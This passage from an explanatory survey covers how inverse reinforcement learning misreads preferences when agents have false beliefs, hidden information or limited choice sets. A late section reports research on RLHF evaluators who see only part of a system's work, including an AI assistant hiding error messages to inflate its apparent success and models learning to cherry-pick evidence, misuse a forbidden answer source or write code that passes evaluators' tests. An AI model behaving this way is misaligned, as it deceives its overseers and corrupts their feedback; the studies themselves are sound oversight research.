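Under slippery movement, choosing right is worth 1, choosing left is worth −1 and the other two choices are worth 0 for both reward functions. An agent who thinks the grid is slippery will therefore keep choosing right whichever reward function she has. An observer who assumes exact movement will infer that she likes moving straight right. But the two reward functions are opposites under exact movement, so if she has the second one, she dislikes moving straight right, and the STARC distance between her reward function and the inferred one is 1 under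 exact movement.

The observer's inference can still fail when the distance is measured under slippery movement. Diagonal moves never happen on an exact grid, so the observer can assign them any reward. If it gives moving diagonally right a reward of −5, choosing right on a slippery grid has an average reward of (1 − 5 − 5)/3 = −3, and the inferred reward function again reverses her preference.

Few people enjoy diagonal steps and dislike straight ones. If the observer knew that she cared only about horizontal direction and was indifferent between diagonal and straight steps, slipperiness would make no difference. As with the discount factor, assuming this helps only if it is true.

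But large rewards that depend on small probabilities are common. Suppose someone pays 1.5 to insure against a loss of 1,000 because she thinks its chance is 2 in 1,000, when it is really 1 in 1,000. An observer who assumes she knows the real chance concludes that avoiding the loss must be worth more than 1,500 to her. Her belief is wrong by a tenth of a percentage point, but the observer overestimates the loss by at least 50%.

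### How much harm a false belief does

Hong and colleagues' bound for false beliefs about the transition function resembles their bound for a wrong discount factor:

divergence ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| and R_max mean the same as before and Δ measures the error in the dynamics. For each state and action, one adds up the absolute differences between the believed and the assumed probabilities of the next states, and Δ is the largest of these sums. In the gamble it is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

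A false belief about one step can make the agent misjudge the value of an action by at most Δ times the value of the whole future, which is at most R_max/(1 − γ). The agent can make the same misjudgement at every later step, which multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

With 4 actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 800 times Δ. The divergence between two such policies cannot exceed about 21 under those conditions, so the bound is informative only if Δ is below about 0.026, which allows an error of 1.3 percentage points in a single probability. Converting the divergence into an error in the reward parameters again requires a unique best fit and strong log-concavity, and it usually loosens the bound further.

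In Hong and colleagues' grid experiments, the errors were much smaller, but the size of a false belief did not reliably predict how much error it caused in the inferred reward. In one of the three grids, that error rose fastest as the agent's belief got worse, and so did the divergence between her policy and the model's. Hong and colleagues conclude that the divergence is the better indicator. This makes sense because a mistaken belief about slipping affects an agent's choices only where a slip would leave her worse off.

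### Inferring beliefs from tasks with known goals

Choices reveal only a combination of belief and reward, so an observer who knows one can work out the other. Suppose the observer knows that a different prize is worth 10 to the woman in the first example, and offers her the same gamble on that prize. If she is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 9, she must think it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The observer can then apply her odds, instead of the true ones, to the original gamble and correctly infer from the 62 per cent who take it that the prize is worth 5.

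Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, do this for sequences of decisions. They assume that the agent follows a maximal causal entropy policy, but for the transition function T that she believes in. The observer watches her carry out several tasks i with known reward functions Rᵢ, and looks for the T and the soft Q-functions Qᵢ that

maximise Σ log πᵢ(a | s), where πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(Qᵢ(s, a)),

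subject to Qᵢ(s, a) = E[Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)] with s′ drawn from T.

The first line maximizes the likelihood of her observed actions, and the second requires them to be consistent with a single set of beliefs. In practice, Reddy and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty on the squared difference between its two sides. The observer cannot learn T from what happened after each action, because those outcomes followed the real dynamics and the agent may have expected something else.

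If the observer has only seen the agent try to reach one known target, it can explain anything she does by supposing that she expected every action to take her straight there. Observing her on several tasks with different targets rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also try assuming that she expects only outcomes that some action could really produce, as if she had mixed up the buttons.

In one simulation, an agent moved around a seven-by-seven grid with its controls scrambled, so that pressing "left" might move it down. Standard IRL failed to recover the agent's rewards when the observer assumed that the agent's beliefs about its controls were correct, and succeeded when the observer first inferred those beliefs from known tasks. An algorithm that inferred beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

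Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to land the spacecraft in Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites. They drew 100 random settings of the game's physics and looked for the mixture of them that would make the players' flying closest to optimal. The players flew as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

The researchers used this result to help the players. At each key press, a program worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go and chose the action whose real effect came closest to that. The program did not need the location of the landing site. Each player played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without it, and the researchers varied which came first.

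| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| "My intended actions were carried out" (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I landed between the flags" (1 to 7) | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I didn't crash" (1 to 7) | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |

The game records are consistent with these ratings. Players succeeded more often and crashed less often with help (p < 0.0001 for both).

This is good evidence that the inferred physics is useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it. The assistance also made the spacecraft fly 30 per cent more slowly on average, which might benefit someone who understood the game perfectly but had slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to work with. To test whether the method improves inferred preferences, they used only simulated agents, whose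 mistakes had the form the method assumes.

The observer has to know the real dynamics and the goals of some tasks, and must assume the agent acts nearly optimally given her beliefs. Her beliefs have to stay the same while she practises and carry over to the tasks with unknown goals. The woman with the gamble would break this last condition if she felt luckier when she wanted a prize more. The beliefs must also be simple; Reddy and colleagues used at most seven parameters for them in tasks with continuous states.

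*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) does not require a description of the agent's beliefs. Its method trains a program on demonstrations whose reward functions are known, and the program learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour, whatever mistakes the behaviour contains. But this approach also depends on people whose goals are already known, and they must make the same mistakes as the person whose preferences the observer wants to infer.

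### Allowing for dynamics the observer does not know

If no such tasks are available, the observer can look for a policy that works reasonably well across a range of possible dynamics. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a program that learns from an expert who acts in a different environment. For example, a self-driving car may learn from recordings of another car that handles differently. The expert understands her own environment, but the program has information only about the one in which it will act.

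Viano and colleagues use a version of maximal causal entropy IRL in which the program looks for rewards that lead it to visit each state as often as the expert did. They show how this goes wrong in a small example. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state, which gives 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a bad state, which gives −1 at every later step. Suppose the good action fails 10 per cent of the time for the expert and never for the program. The expert always takes the good action but ends up in the bad state in a tenth of her attempts. To match this record, the program takes the bad action a tenth of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, its policy is worth 7.2, whereas always taking the good action would be worth 9.

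Viano and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary opponent, which takes control with probability 1 − α and chooses the worst available action. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how often the program and the opponent together visit each state.
2. Raise the reward of states that the expert visited more often than this, and lower the reward of states that she visited less often.
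3. Find the program's best policy against the opponent under the new rewards, and the opponent's best policy against the program.

Once the rewards converge, the program keeps its own policy and discards the opponent. In the example, an opponent with a 10 per cent chance of taking control accounts for every visit to the bad state. The program can then match the expert's record without any loss by taking the good action whenever it has control.

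The general guarantee is less impressive. Let d be the distance between the two transition functions, measured in the same way as Δ above. For the standard method, Viano and colleagues prove that the loss caused by the mismatch is at most

γ × R_max × d / (1 − γ)²,

and that no tighter bound of this kind is possible. With an opponent, the bound is

R_max × [γd + 2(1 − α)] / (1 − γ)²,

which is larger. If rewards are at most 1, the discount factor is 0.9, d is 0.2 and α is 0.9, the bounds are 18 and 38, but no policy can lose more than 20. Viano and colleagues prove that the opponent removes the loss only in their three-state example, though they also derive a tighter bound for cases in which no policy in the program's environment can match the expert's record.

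The general case for the method therefore rests on experiments. Viano and colleagues used five small grid worlds and added random movement to the expert's environment, the program's environment or both. The standard method did worse as the two environments became more different. The version with an opponent performed about as well as a program that knew the true rewards, though it sometimes did slightly worse than the standard method when the expert's environment had little randomness. A similar algorithm also beat its standard counterpart in a world with continuous states and actions. But the main comparison used whichever α worked best. A real user would have to choose α in advance, and could make the opponent so weak that much of the original problem remains or so strong that the program becomes overcautious. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1 − α to half the estimated distance between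 the environments.

These results don't conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because Viano and colleagues measure how well a policy performs in one known environment, not whether the inferred rewards would rank policies correctly elsewhere. Their method also doesn't correct false beliefs. The woman who misjudges the gamble faces the same real odds as a program that acts for her, so the opponent has no mismatch between environments to represent. To reproduce her results, the program would have to gamble as often as she does.

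*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also deals with only part of the problem. It includes a guarantee that a reward function inferred from a mistaken expert works under new dynamics about as well as the expert's mistakes allow, provided that a reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour. That condition fits an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal, but explaining behaviour that comes from a false belief can require a very different reward function, such as one with a prize of 9 instead of 5.

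*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers AI systems whose beliefs about the world are unknown. It examines which actions a system might take in a changed environment under any set of beliefs that fits its past behaviour, without trying to pick out the right set. An observer who applied this approach to the gamble would report that the woman might or might not refuse it if someone told her the true odds.

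### Rational expectations

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, which means that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. In their count for the earlier example, 300 of the 321 unknown numbers are the agent's beliefs about which state comes next. Under rational expectations, an analyst can estimate all 300 from records of what actually happened. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) still derives behaviour from rewards and a single transition function in this way, even though one of its aims is to predict what would happen if the dynamics changed.

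The assumption that people know the likely effects of their actions is easiest to defend for decisions that they make often and get quick feedback on. A manager who has replaced hundreds of bus engines probably has a fair idea of how soon an old one will fail. Someone choosing a pension has no such experience, and may not learn for decades whether she chose well.

An analyst can drop the assumption if the rewards are known. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. It is reasonable to assume that a server cares only about winning the game, so the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the analyst can infer from the serves how players think each direction affects their chance of winning. Reddy and colleagues apply the same reasoning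 to Lunar Lander.

Observing people in more than one environment can also narrow down their rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues (2021) that two environments with sufficiently different transition functions can determine the reward function up to a constant. But this works only if the agent knows how the environments differ. If the true odds of the gamble rise from 50 to 70 per cent and the woman still believes they are 90, her behaviour does not change. The observer then infers a prize of 9 from the first set of choices and 6.4 from the second. This disagreement is at least a warning, since her preferences had no reason to change.

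### Asking people what they expect

The most direct way to learn someone's beliefs is to ask. If the woman says that the gamble succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but acts as if it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, an observer who uses her answer puts the prize at 5.6, which is much closer to the truth than 9. Suitable data exist for firms as well as households. *Production function estimation using subjective expectations data* (2024) lists many surveys that ask businesses what they expect, including one by Germany's central bank.

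Survey answers fit rational expectations badly. If everyone knew the actual probabilities, as rational expectations assumes, everyone would give the same answer. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) calls this the "communism of beliefs" and contrasts it with the widespread disagreement between survey respondents.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. The same paper describes a study by Enke and Graeber (2023), who asked people for their beliefs and then how certain they were of them. People who are unsure may give answers that they would not act on. If the woman says "fifty-fifty" because she has never thought about the odds, the observer will again infer a prize of 9, and the survey will appear to support it.

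Economists have begun to put measured expectations into their models. One approach in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations* is to calculate the prices at which markets would balance today given what people say they expect, whether or not those expectations are right. This requires survey data on what people expect for the quantities that matter in the model, such as future wages and interest rates.

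Using measured beliefs replaces one strong assumption with several weaker ones. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) adds measured biases in average survey expectations to a model of consumption. It still assumes that people understand their own decision problem, plan consistently with their beliefs, and have correct beliefs about the risks that affect only them. Relaxing the restrictions on individual beliefs would require data on how people's expectations vary with their circumstances, which its surveys do not provide.

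People's beliefs can be correct on average even when each person is wrong. Suppose two people each choose between a sure 4 and a gamble that yields either a prize they both value at 5 or nothing. The gamble succeeds 50 per cent of the time, but one person thinks it succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other thinks 10 per cent. Their average belief is correct, so a survey that looked only at the average would find no bias. The first person gambles and the second takes the sure 4. An observer who assumes both hold the average belief concludes that the prize is worth more than 8 to the first and less than 8 to the second, and so mistakes a disagreement about the odds for a difference in preferences.

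## Errors about what the agent can see and remember

Someone can know what her actions do and still choose badly because she doesn't know what situation she is in. A commuter who cycles to work under a black cloud may understand the risk of rain but have decided to cycle before she saw the sky. An MDP can't represent this, because its policies choose actions according to the true state. An observer who uses one therefore assumes that the agent can see everything the model includes in the state.

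A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption. It adds two parts to an MDP: a set of observations, and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent sees only the observations. She acts on a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the world might be in, and a rational agent updates it by Bayes' rule. After she takes action a and observes o, her new belief is

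b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where b is her old belief, O(o | s′) is the probability of the observation in the new state, and the sum runs over the old states s. As Chang, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, explain, this belief contains everything in her history that matters for her next decision. She is therefore still solving an MDP, but its states are her beliefs, and the observer has recorded something else.

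### Looking for the keys

Suppose a woman's keys are either in her coat or in her desk, and she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they are in the coat. Each check gives her a reward of −1. If she starts with the coat, she expects to make 1.3 checks, because 30 per cent of the time she will need to check the desk as well. If she starts with the desk, she expects to make 1.7. Starting with the coat is better by 0.4, so if she is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, she starts there on 60 per cent of mornings.

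The observer knows where the keys are each morning and assumes that she knows too. When the keys are in the desk, someone who knew this would gain nothing from checking the coat unless she valued the check itself. She still checks the coat first 60 per cent of the time, so the observer infers that she values checking it at 0.4. On mornings when the keys are in the coat, the same reasoning gives a value of −0.4 for checking the desk.

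| | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the coat | −1 | 0.4 |
| Checking the desk | −1 | −0.4 |

The inferred rewards reproduce her first choices exactly. An assistant that maximised these rewards would send her to the coat first even when it knew that the keys were in the desk. The observer could catch the mistake by watching what she does after she finds the keys, since someone who enjoyed checking her coat would keep checking it. But this is impossible if the record stops when she finds them.

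Her behaviour can also look random when it isn't. Suppose she overlooks the keys one time in five when she checks the right place. After a fruitless check of the coat, her belief that they are there falls from 70 per cent to

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3) ≈ 32 per cent,

so she tries the desk. If she finds nothing there either, her belief in the coat returns to 70 per cent and she goes back to it. If the keys were in the coat all along, the observer's state has not changed: they are in the coat and she hasn't found them. An MDP policy gives each action one fixed probability in that state. The observer therefore mistakes a definite rule for wavering between the two places, with a mild preference for the coat.

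Bayes' rule also assumes that she remembers what she has done. Suppose she checks the coat, forgets that she has, and checks it again. An observer who uses a POMDP but does not allow for forgetting has to explain the second check by her beliefs. It would be sensible only if she thought she overlooked the keys more than 43 per cent of the time, so the observer wrongly infers that she believes this.

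### A walk to a closed shop

The restaurant grid that Evans and colleagues used to study temptation also has a noodle shop. In one version the shop is closed, and Beth, who takes a longer route to the vegetarian café, may not know this. An observer who assumes she does know has to explain the detour in another way, such as avoidance of the doughnut shop, random error or a taste for long walks.

Evans and colleagues' observer instead infers each agent's preferences together with her belief about which restaurants are open. When Beth is nearly sure the noodle shop is open, her route is most plausible if she likes noodles a lot. When she doesn't believe it is open, the observer can't tell from her route whether she likes noodles.

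Allowing for an agent's ignorance can reverse the inferred preference. Alice had passed up a nearer branch of the doughnut shop, so she seemed to prefer the café and to have given in to temptation. If she did not know about that branch, she may have wanted doughnuts from the start.

To see whether people reason this way, Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain Alice's route and 40 to explain Beth's, without telling them what either agent knew or liked. Nearly all the explanations fell into four categories: the agent didn't know that the nearer doughnut shop was open, wrongly thought that the noodle shop was open, preferred one doughnut shop to the other, or was time-inconsistent. The researchers compared how often people gave each explanation with how probable the route was under their model if that explanation were true. For both routes, the top three explanations were the same on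 both measures.

Two unrelated rankings of four categories would agree on which three rank highest a quarter of the time, because they only need to agree on which ranks last. People brought up false beliefs without prompting, which is more telling. Both people and the model also rated false beliefs and preferences above time inconsistency, which can explain these routes only if the agent's rewards fall within a narrow range.

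### Working out what the agent believed

Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim adapted IRL to POMDPs in 2011, for an observer who knows every part of the problem except the rewards. The observer can't see the agent's beliefs, but can calculate them by applying Bayes' rule to the agent's recorded actions and observations. IRL then proceeds as usual, with beliefs in place of states.

Chang and colleagues also estimate the hidden dynamics, in three steps:

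1. Find the transition and observation probabilities that make the recorded observations most likely.
2. Use them to calculate the agent's belief at each step.
3. Find the rewards that make her recorded actions most likely, assuming that she follows a softmax policy given those beliefs.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on simulated managers of 3,000 buses, who decided 100 times whether to maintain or replace an engine. Each engine was in good or bad condition, but the managers saw only its mileage. They also fitted a standard MDP that treated mileage as the whole state.

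| Cost | True | POMDP estimate | MDP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining a good engine | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Maintaining a bad engine | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Replacing an engine | 9.24 | 9.23 | 9.81 |

The MDP has only one maintenance cost, which is more than five times too high for a good engine.

On a widely studied set of real bus records, the POMDP raised the log-likelihood from −4,495 to −3,819. The log-likelihood also covers predictions of mileage, so not all of the improvement comes from a better account of the manager's decisions. The estimated monthly cost of maintaining an engine with 300,000 miles was about $28 in good condition and $120 in bad condition, but the standard error for good engines is as large as the estimate.

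The first step reintroduces the assumption of rational expectations, even about things nobody can see. The observer also has to know the number of hidden states, the discount factor and the rewards of one action in every state. The agent's initial belief matters less, because its influence fades as she makes more observations.

Neuroscientists who use inverse rational control assume that an animal or person acts rationally given its own model of the task, which may be wrong. They then look for the combination of model and rewards that makes the animal's or person's actions most probable. Minhae Kwon and colleagues extended the approach to continuous movement in 2020.

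The search for the keys shows how an observer can sometimes infer both the woman's beliefs and her preferences. The order in which she checks the two places depends on where she thinks the keys are, but not on how much she wants them. When she gives up depends on both. If the order of her checks implies that, when she stops, she thinks the next check has a 10 per cent chance of success, the keys are worth about 10 to her, because a check costs 1. The observer must still assume that she is rational given her beliefs, and so would misinterpret her forgetfulness as before.

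*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies single yes-or-no decisions and finds that an observer can identify preferences more easily when the decision is more uncertain. For example, a doctor who knows which patients are ill will treat only those, whether she thinks a missed illness is twice or ten times as bad as needless treatment. If she is unsure who is ill and treats anyone with more than a 20 per cent chance of illness, she must consider a missed illness four times as bad as needless treatment. But the observer has to know how likely illness seemed to her, because an observer who assumed she knew who was ill would conclude that she likes treating healthy people.

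### When the agent sees more than the observer

The agent may also have information that the observer lacks. Suppose the commuter has a perfect weather forecast. The bicycle is worth 10.8 to her on dry mornings and 1.8 on wet ones, and the bus is always worth 8. She cycles on the 80 per cent of mornings that are dry and takes the bus on the rest, so she never makes a mistake.

An observer who assumes that the agent knows only the average chance of rain, and that β is 1, infers that cycling is better by ln 4, or about 1.4. The true average difference is 1, so the observer might attribute the extra 0.4 to a dislike of the bus. If rain began to fall on half of all mornings, the observer would predict that she cycles on 21 per cent of them, but she would actually cycle on 50 per cent. The one sign of the error is that she never cycles in the rain, as someone who knew only the average chance sometimes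 would.

Economists add a random term to each action's reward to represent the agent's private information. This term is better at representing what makes an action unpleasant, such as a sore knee, than what the agent knows about the future, such as a forecast. In Chang and colleagues' version, for instance, the term must not help to predict what happens next, so it cannot represent a useful forecast.

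### Judging an AI system by its log

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare examples of a system's behaviour, a program infers a reward function from their choices, and the developers train the system to maximise that function. The human evaluator is therefore the agent whose preferences the program infers, and she may be wrong about what she is comparing. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of a ball, because the hand appeared to be grasping it.

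*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an evaluator who sees only part of what a system did. She forms a belief about the rest and chooses between examples by the Boltzmann formula, using their expected value under that belief. The program that infers her preferences assumes she saw everything. If the same events always look the same to her, the program rewards the system for how good its work looks to her.

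Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the policy that is really best:

- In deceptive inflation, the system leads the evaluator to overestimate its work more, and its work looks better to her as a result.
- In overjustification, the system leads her to underestimate its work less, but the work itself is worse.

They prove that if the policies that look best are not actually best, RLHF produces at least one of these failures. A policy looks better than it is by its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference must be larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

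In the main example, an AI assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1, and can try to install a second program. Success is worth another 10 and failure −5. The assistant can also switch off error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log, but a hidden failure is worth −6. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. In the table's first case, the second installation works half the time, and the evaluator assigns a 50 per cent probability to a hidden failure when she sees such a log. In the second case, the installation works one time in ten, and she assigns a 90 per cent probability to a hidden failure.

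| After installing the driver | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case the assistant learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the second it should stop, but stopping looks suspicious, so it learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, which is overjustification. More suspicion doesn't simply solve the problem, because with these rewards hiding errors looks better than trying openly unless the evaluator's suspicion is above 83 per cent, and at that level she may penalise an assistant that was right to stop.

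The gap between apparent and true value would disappear if she knew the system's policy and reasoned perfectly. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) likewise proves that a person who knows an assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities about the world even if the assistant withholds information. But training keeps changing the policy, so she would also have to know how it changes.

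### When the program knows what the evaluator believes

If the program has an exact model of what the evaluator believes after reading each log, it can attribute her approval to what she thought had happened. For example, if she approved of the robot hand because she thought it had grasped the ball, the program can reward grasping.

But her feedback still can't distinguish between outcomes that look the same to her. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so her choices reveal only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks they are equally likely, a value of 11 for both fits her choices just as well as 1 for a success with the messages left on and 21 for one with them switched off. A system trained on the second pair of values would hide errors again.

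Lang and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of ambiguity that remains, apart from a constant added to every value. It consists of every change to the rewards that leaves the expected value the same under each belief the evaluator might form. These changes resemble S'-redistribution, but they can alter which policy is best. In some problems no such change exists, and the evaluator's feedback then determines the best policy.

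Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated evaluators whose beliefs were available to the program, using two installation tasks with two settings each. Standard RLHF chose the wrong action in all four settings, and the corrected version chose the right one in three. In one of those three, the feedback was still ambiguous, and they attribute the success to luck. They also give an example in which some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

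A real program would know the evaluator's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause at most proportional errors in the inferred values. The constant of proportionality can be large, though, when the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish between two outcomes.

Few people form beliefs about every step of a long task, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. They assume that the evaluator's judgement is a weighted sum of the features she believes are present. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough between observations to separate the effects of every feature that can vary in the environment. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could supply the features, but they have not tested this.

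### Showing the evaluator more

Developers could avoid some of these problems by letting evaluators see more of what a system does. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded small language models only for correct answers, and the models' use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1 per cent of cases to over 99 per cent.

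Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how much a fuller view of an agent's behaviour helps an evaluator, using an AI judge in place of a human. He inserted faults into the records of a simulated customer-support agent, such as a refund issued without the required check. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching faultless records just as often. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 faultless records.

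People may not have time to check everything they can see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers and 14 points more of the programs, although the models' accuracy barely improved. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. The evaluators were misled because they lacked time, not because part of the record was missing, so a complete log would not have prevented this,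 even though it looks like deceptive inflation.

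## Errors about which options the agent considered

An agent's choice is evidence about her preferences only in comparison with the options she didn't take. Not taking an option is evidence against her preferring it only if she noticed it and could have taken it. The options that meet both conditions form her choice set. Observers usually assume that this set contains every action the MDP allows.

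*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a supermarket that sells two packets of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheap and dull but contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. An observer who assumes she noticed both packets concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

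The error is in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which should cover only the options in the shopper's choice set. Suppose β is 1 and the shopper is thrifty, but the observer starts out thinking she is equally likely to be thrifty or to like the flashy packaging. A thrifty shopper values the cheap packet of peanuts at 3 and the flashy one at 1, while a shopper who likes the packaging values the cheap one at 1 and the flashy one at 3. Both value leaving without peanuts at 0.

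| Choice set the observer assumes | Thrifty shopper buys the flashy packet | Packaging-lover buys the flashy packet | Inferred probability that she likes the packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashy packet or nothing (correct) | 73% | 95% | 57% |
| Either packet or nothing | 11% | 84% | 88% |

An observer who assumes the correct set of options eventually learns the truth. A thrifty shopper who sees only the flashy packet goes home without peanuts on 27 per cent of trips, compared with 5 per cent for a packaging-lover, so each trip without a purchase favours the truth by 5.7 to 1. Under the wrong set, the observer expects both kinds of shopper to go home without peanuts equally often. Those trips provide no evidence, and every purchase multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong answer by 7.4.

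### Five kinds of error

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the assumed set of options compares with the real one and by whether the agent could choose the best option in either set.

| Class | Observer's set compared with the agent's | Best option open to the agent? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
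| B2 | Larger | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The peanut error belongs to B2. There is no B1, because an observer's set that includes only options the agent has cannot contain one the agent lacks. The classification also leaves out agents who choose something outside the observer's set, since the observer would immediately know that the set is wrong.

The regrets come from simulations in four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in her choice set, and the observer inferred how much she minded lava and how much she minded each extra step. Freedman and colleagues drew the choice sets at random, with 24 cases for each class. Regret is the reward an assistant loses by planning with preferences inferred from the wrong choice set instead of the right one. It can be negative because even the right set leaves some uncertainty, and a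 wrong one may happen to bring the observer's estimate closer to the truth.

The median regret was 0 in every class, so the wrong set often made no difference to the assistant's route. The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret. One had a regret of 24.7, half the total for all 24 cases.

People don't overlook options at random, so Freedman and colleagues tested a more realistic bias in a fifth grid. The person took "goal" to mean the end of the route and considered only routes that finished there. She therefore missed a route that avoided the lava and demonstrated a long one that went through it. The observer assumed she had considered the lava-free route and rejected it. The regret was 0.666, nearly three times the average for B2. The observer was also less confident than it would have been with the right set (an entropy change of −0.614, where negative values mean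 too little confidence).

### When the errors cancel

The average regrets for A1 and A2 are exact opposites. Freedman and colleagues explain this with a theorem about swapping the two choice sets:

1. Suppose the agent has set X and chooses c, while the observer assumes set Y. The regret is the return from interpreting c with X, minus the return from interpreting it with Y.
2. Now give the agent Y and let the observer assume X. If she still chooses c, the same two returns appear in the opposite order, so the regret has the same size and the opposite sign.
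3. If both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

For example, if X leads to a plan worth 7 and Y to a plan worth 5, the observer's mistake lowers the plan's value by 2 when the agent's set is X and raises it by 2 when the set is Y. Swapping the sets turns an A1 case into an A2 case, so the theorem applies to the two classes together. It also applies to A3 alone, where the measured average was close to zero.

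The theorem applies only if the agent would choose the same thing from either set. The peanut shopper wouldn't, because she would buy the cheap packet if she saw it. The two arrangements are also unlikely to be equally common in practice, because an observer who lists every possible action will usually assume a set that is too large rather than too small.

### Learning the opposite of the truth

The worst errors occur when the agent picks the best of a bad set and the observer compares her choice only with better options. Suppose a shopper who dislikes paying sees two packets, one at £4 and one at £6, and buys the cheaper one. The observer thinks it equally likely that she gains or loses 1 unit of value for each extra pound she pays, and assumes that β is 1.

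| Prices the observer thinks she saw | Inferred probability that she dislikes paying |
|---|---|
| £4, £6 (correct) | 88% |
| £2, £3, £4, £6 (class B2) | 44% |
| £2, £3, £4 (class B3) | 12% |

In the last row, she seems to have picked the most expensive packet available. Freedman and colleagues show the same reversal in a grid. A person who has only two routes, both bad, takes the one with slightly less lava. Every other route the observer considers is shorter and has even less lava, so the observer concludes that she likes lava and long routes.

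Only B3 allows a complete reversal of this kind. In A3, her choice is the best option in the observer's set. In B2, the set includes everything she rejected, so it contains something worse than her choice as long as she had any alternative. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of assuming a large set.

### Assuming too many options or too few

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) give the opposite advice in *I Know What You Meant*. In their example, a person steering a robot arm with a joystick wants it to carry a cup of coffee upright, but the best she can do spills three-quarters of the coffee. An observer who assumes she could have kept the cup level concludes that she wanted to spill the coffee.

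Their argument assumes a perfectly rational agent. If she could have taken every option in the observer's set, her choice is the best of them under her true reward function, so the observer never rules that function out. At worst, the set contains only her choice, and the observer learns nothing. If the set includes an option she couldn't have taken, that option may be better than her choice under her true reward function, in which case the observer rules that function out with complete confidence.

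The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because in both analyses the worst errors come from including options the agent never had. A small set is safe if the observer knows that the agent had every option in it. An observer who doesn't know this may do better to add options, since some may be worse than the one the agent chose. In the price example, adding the £6 packet to the last row's set raises the probability of the truth from 12 to 44 per cent.

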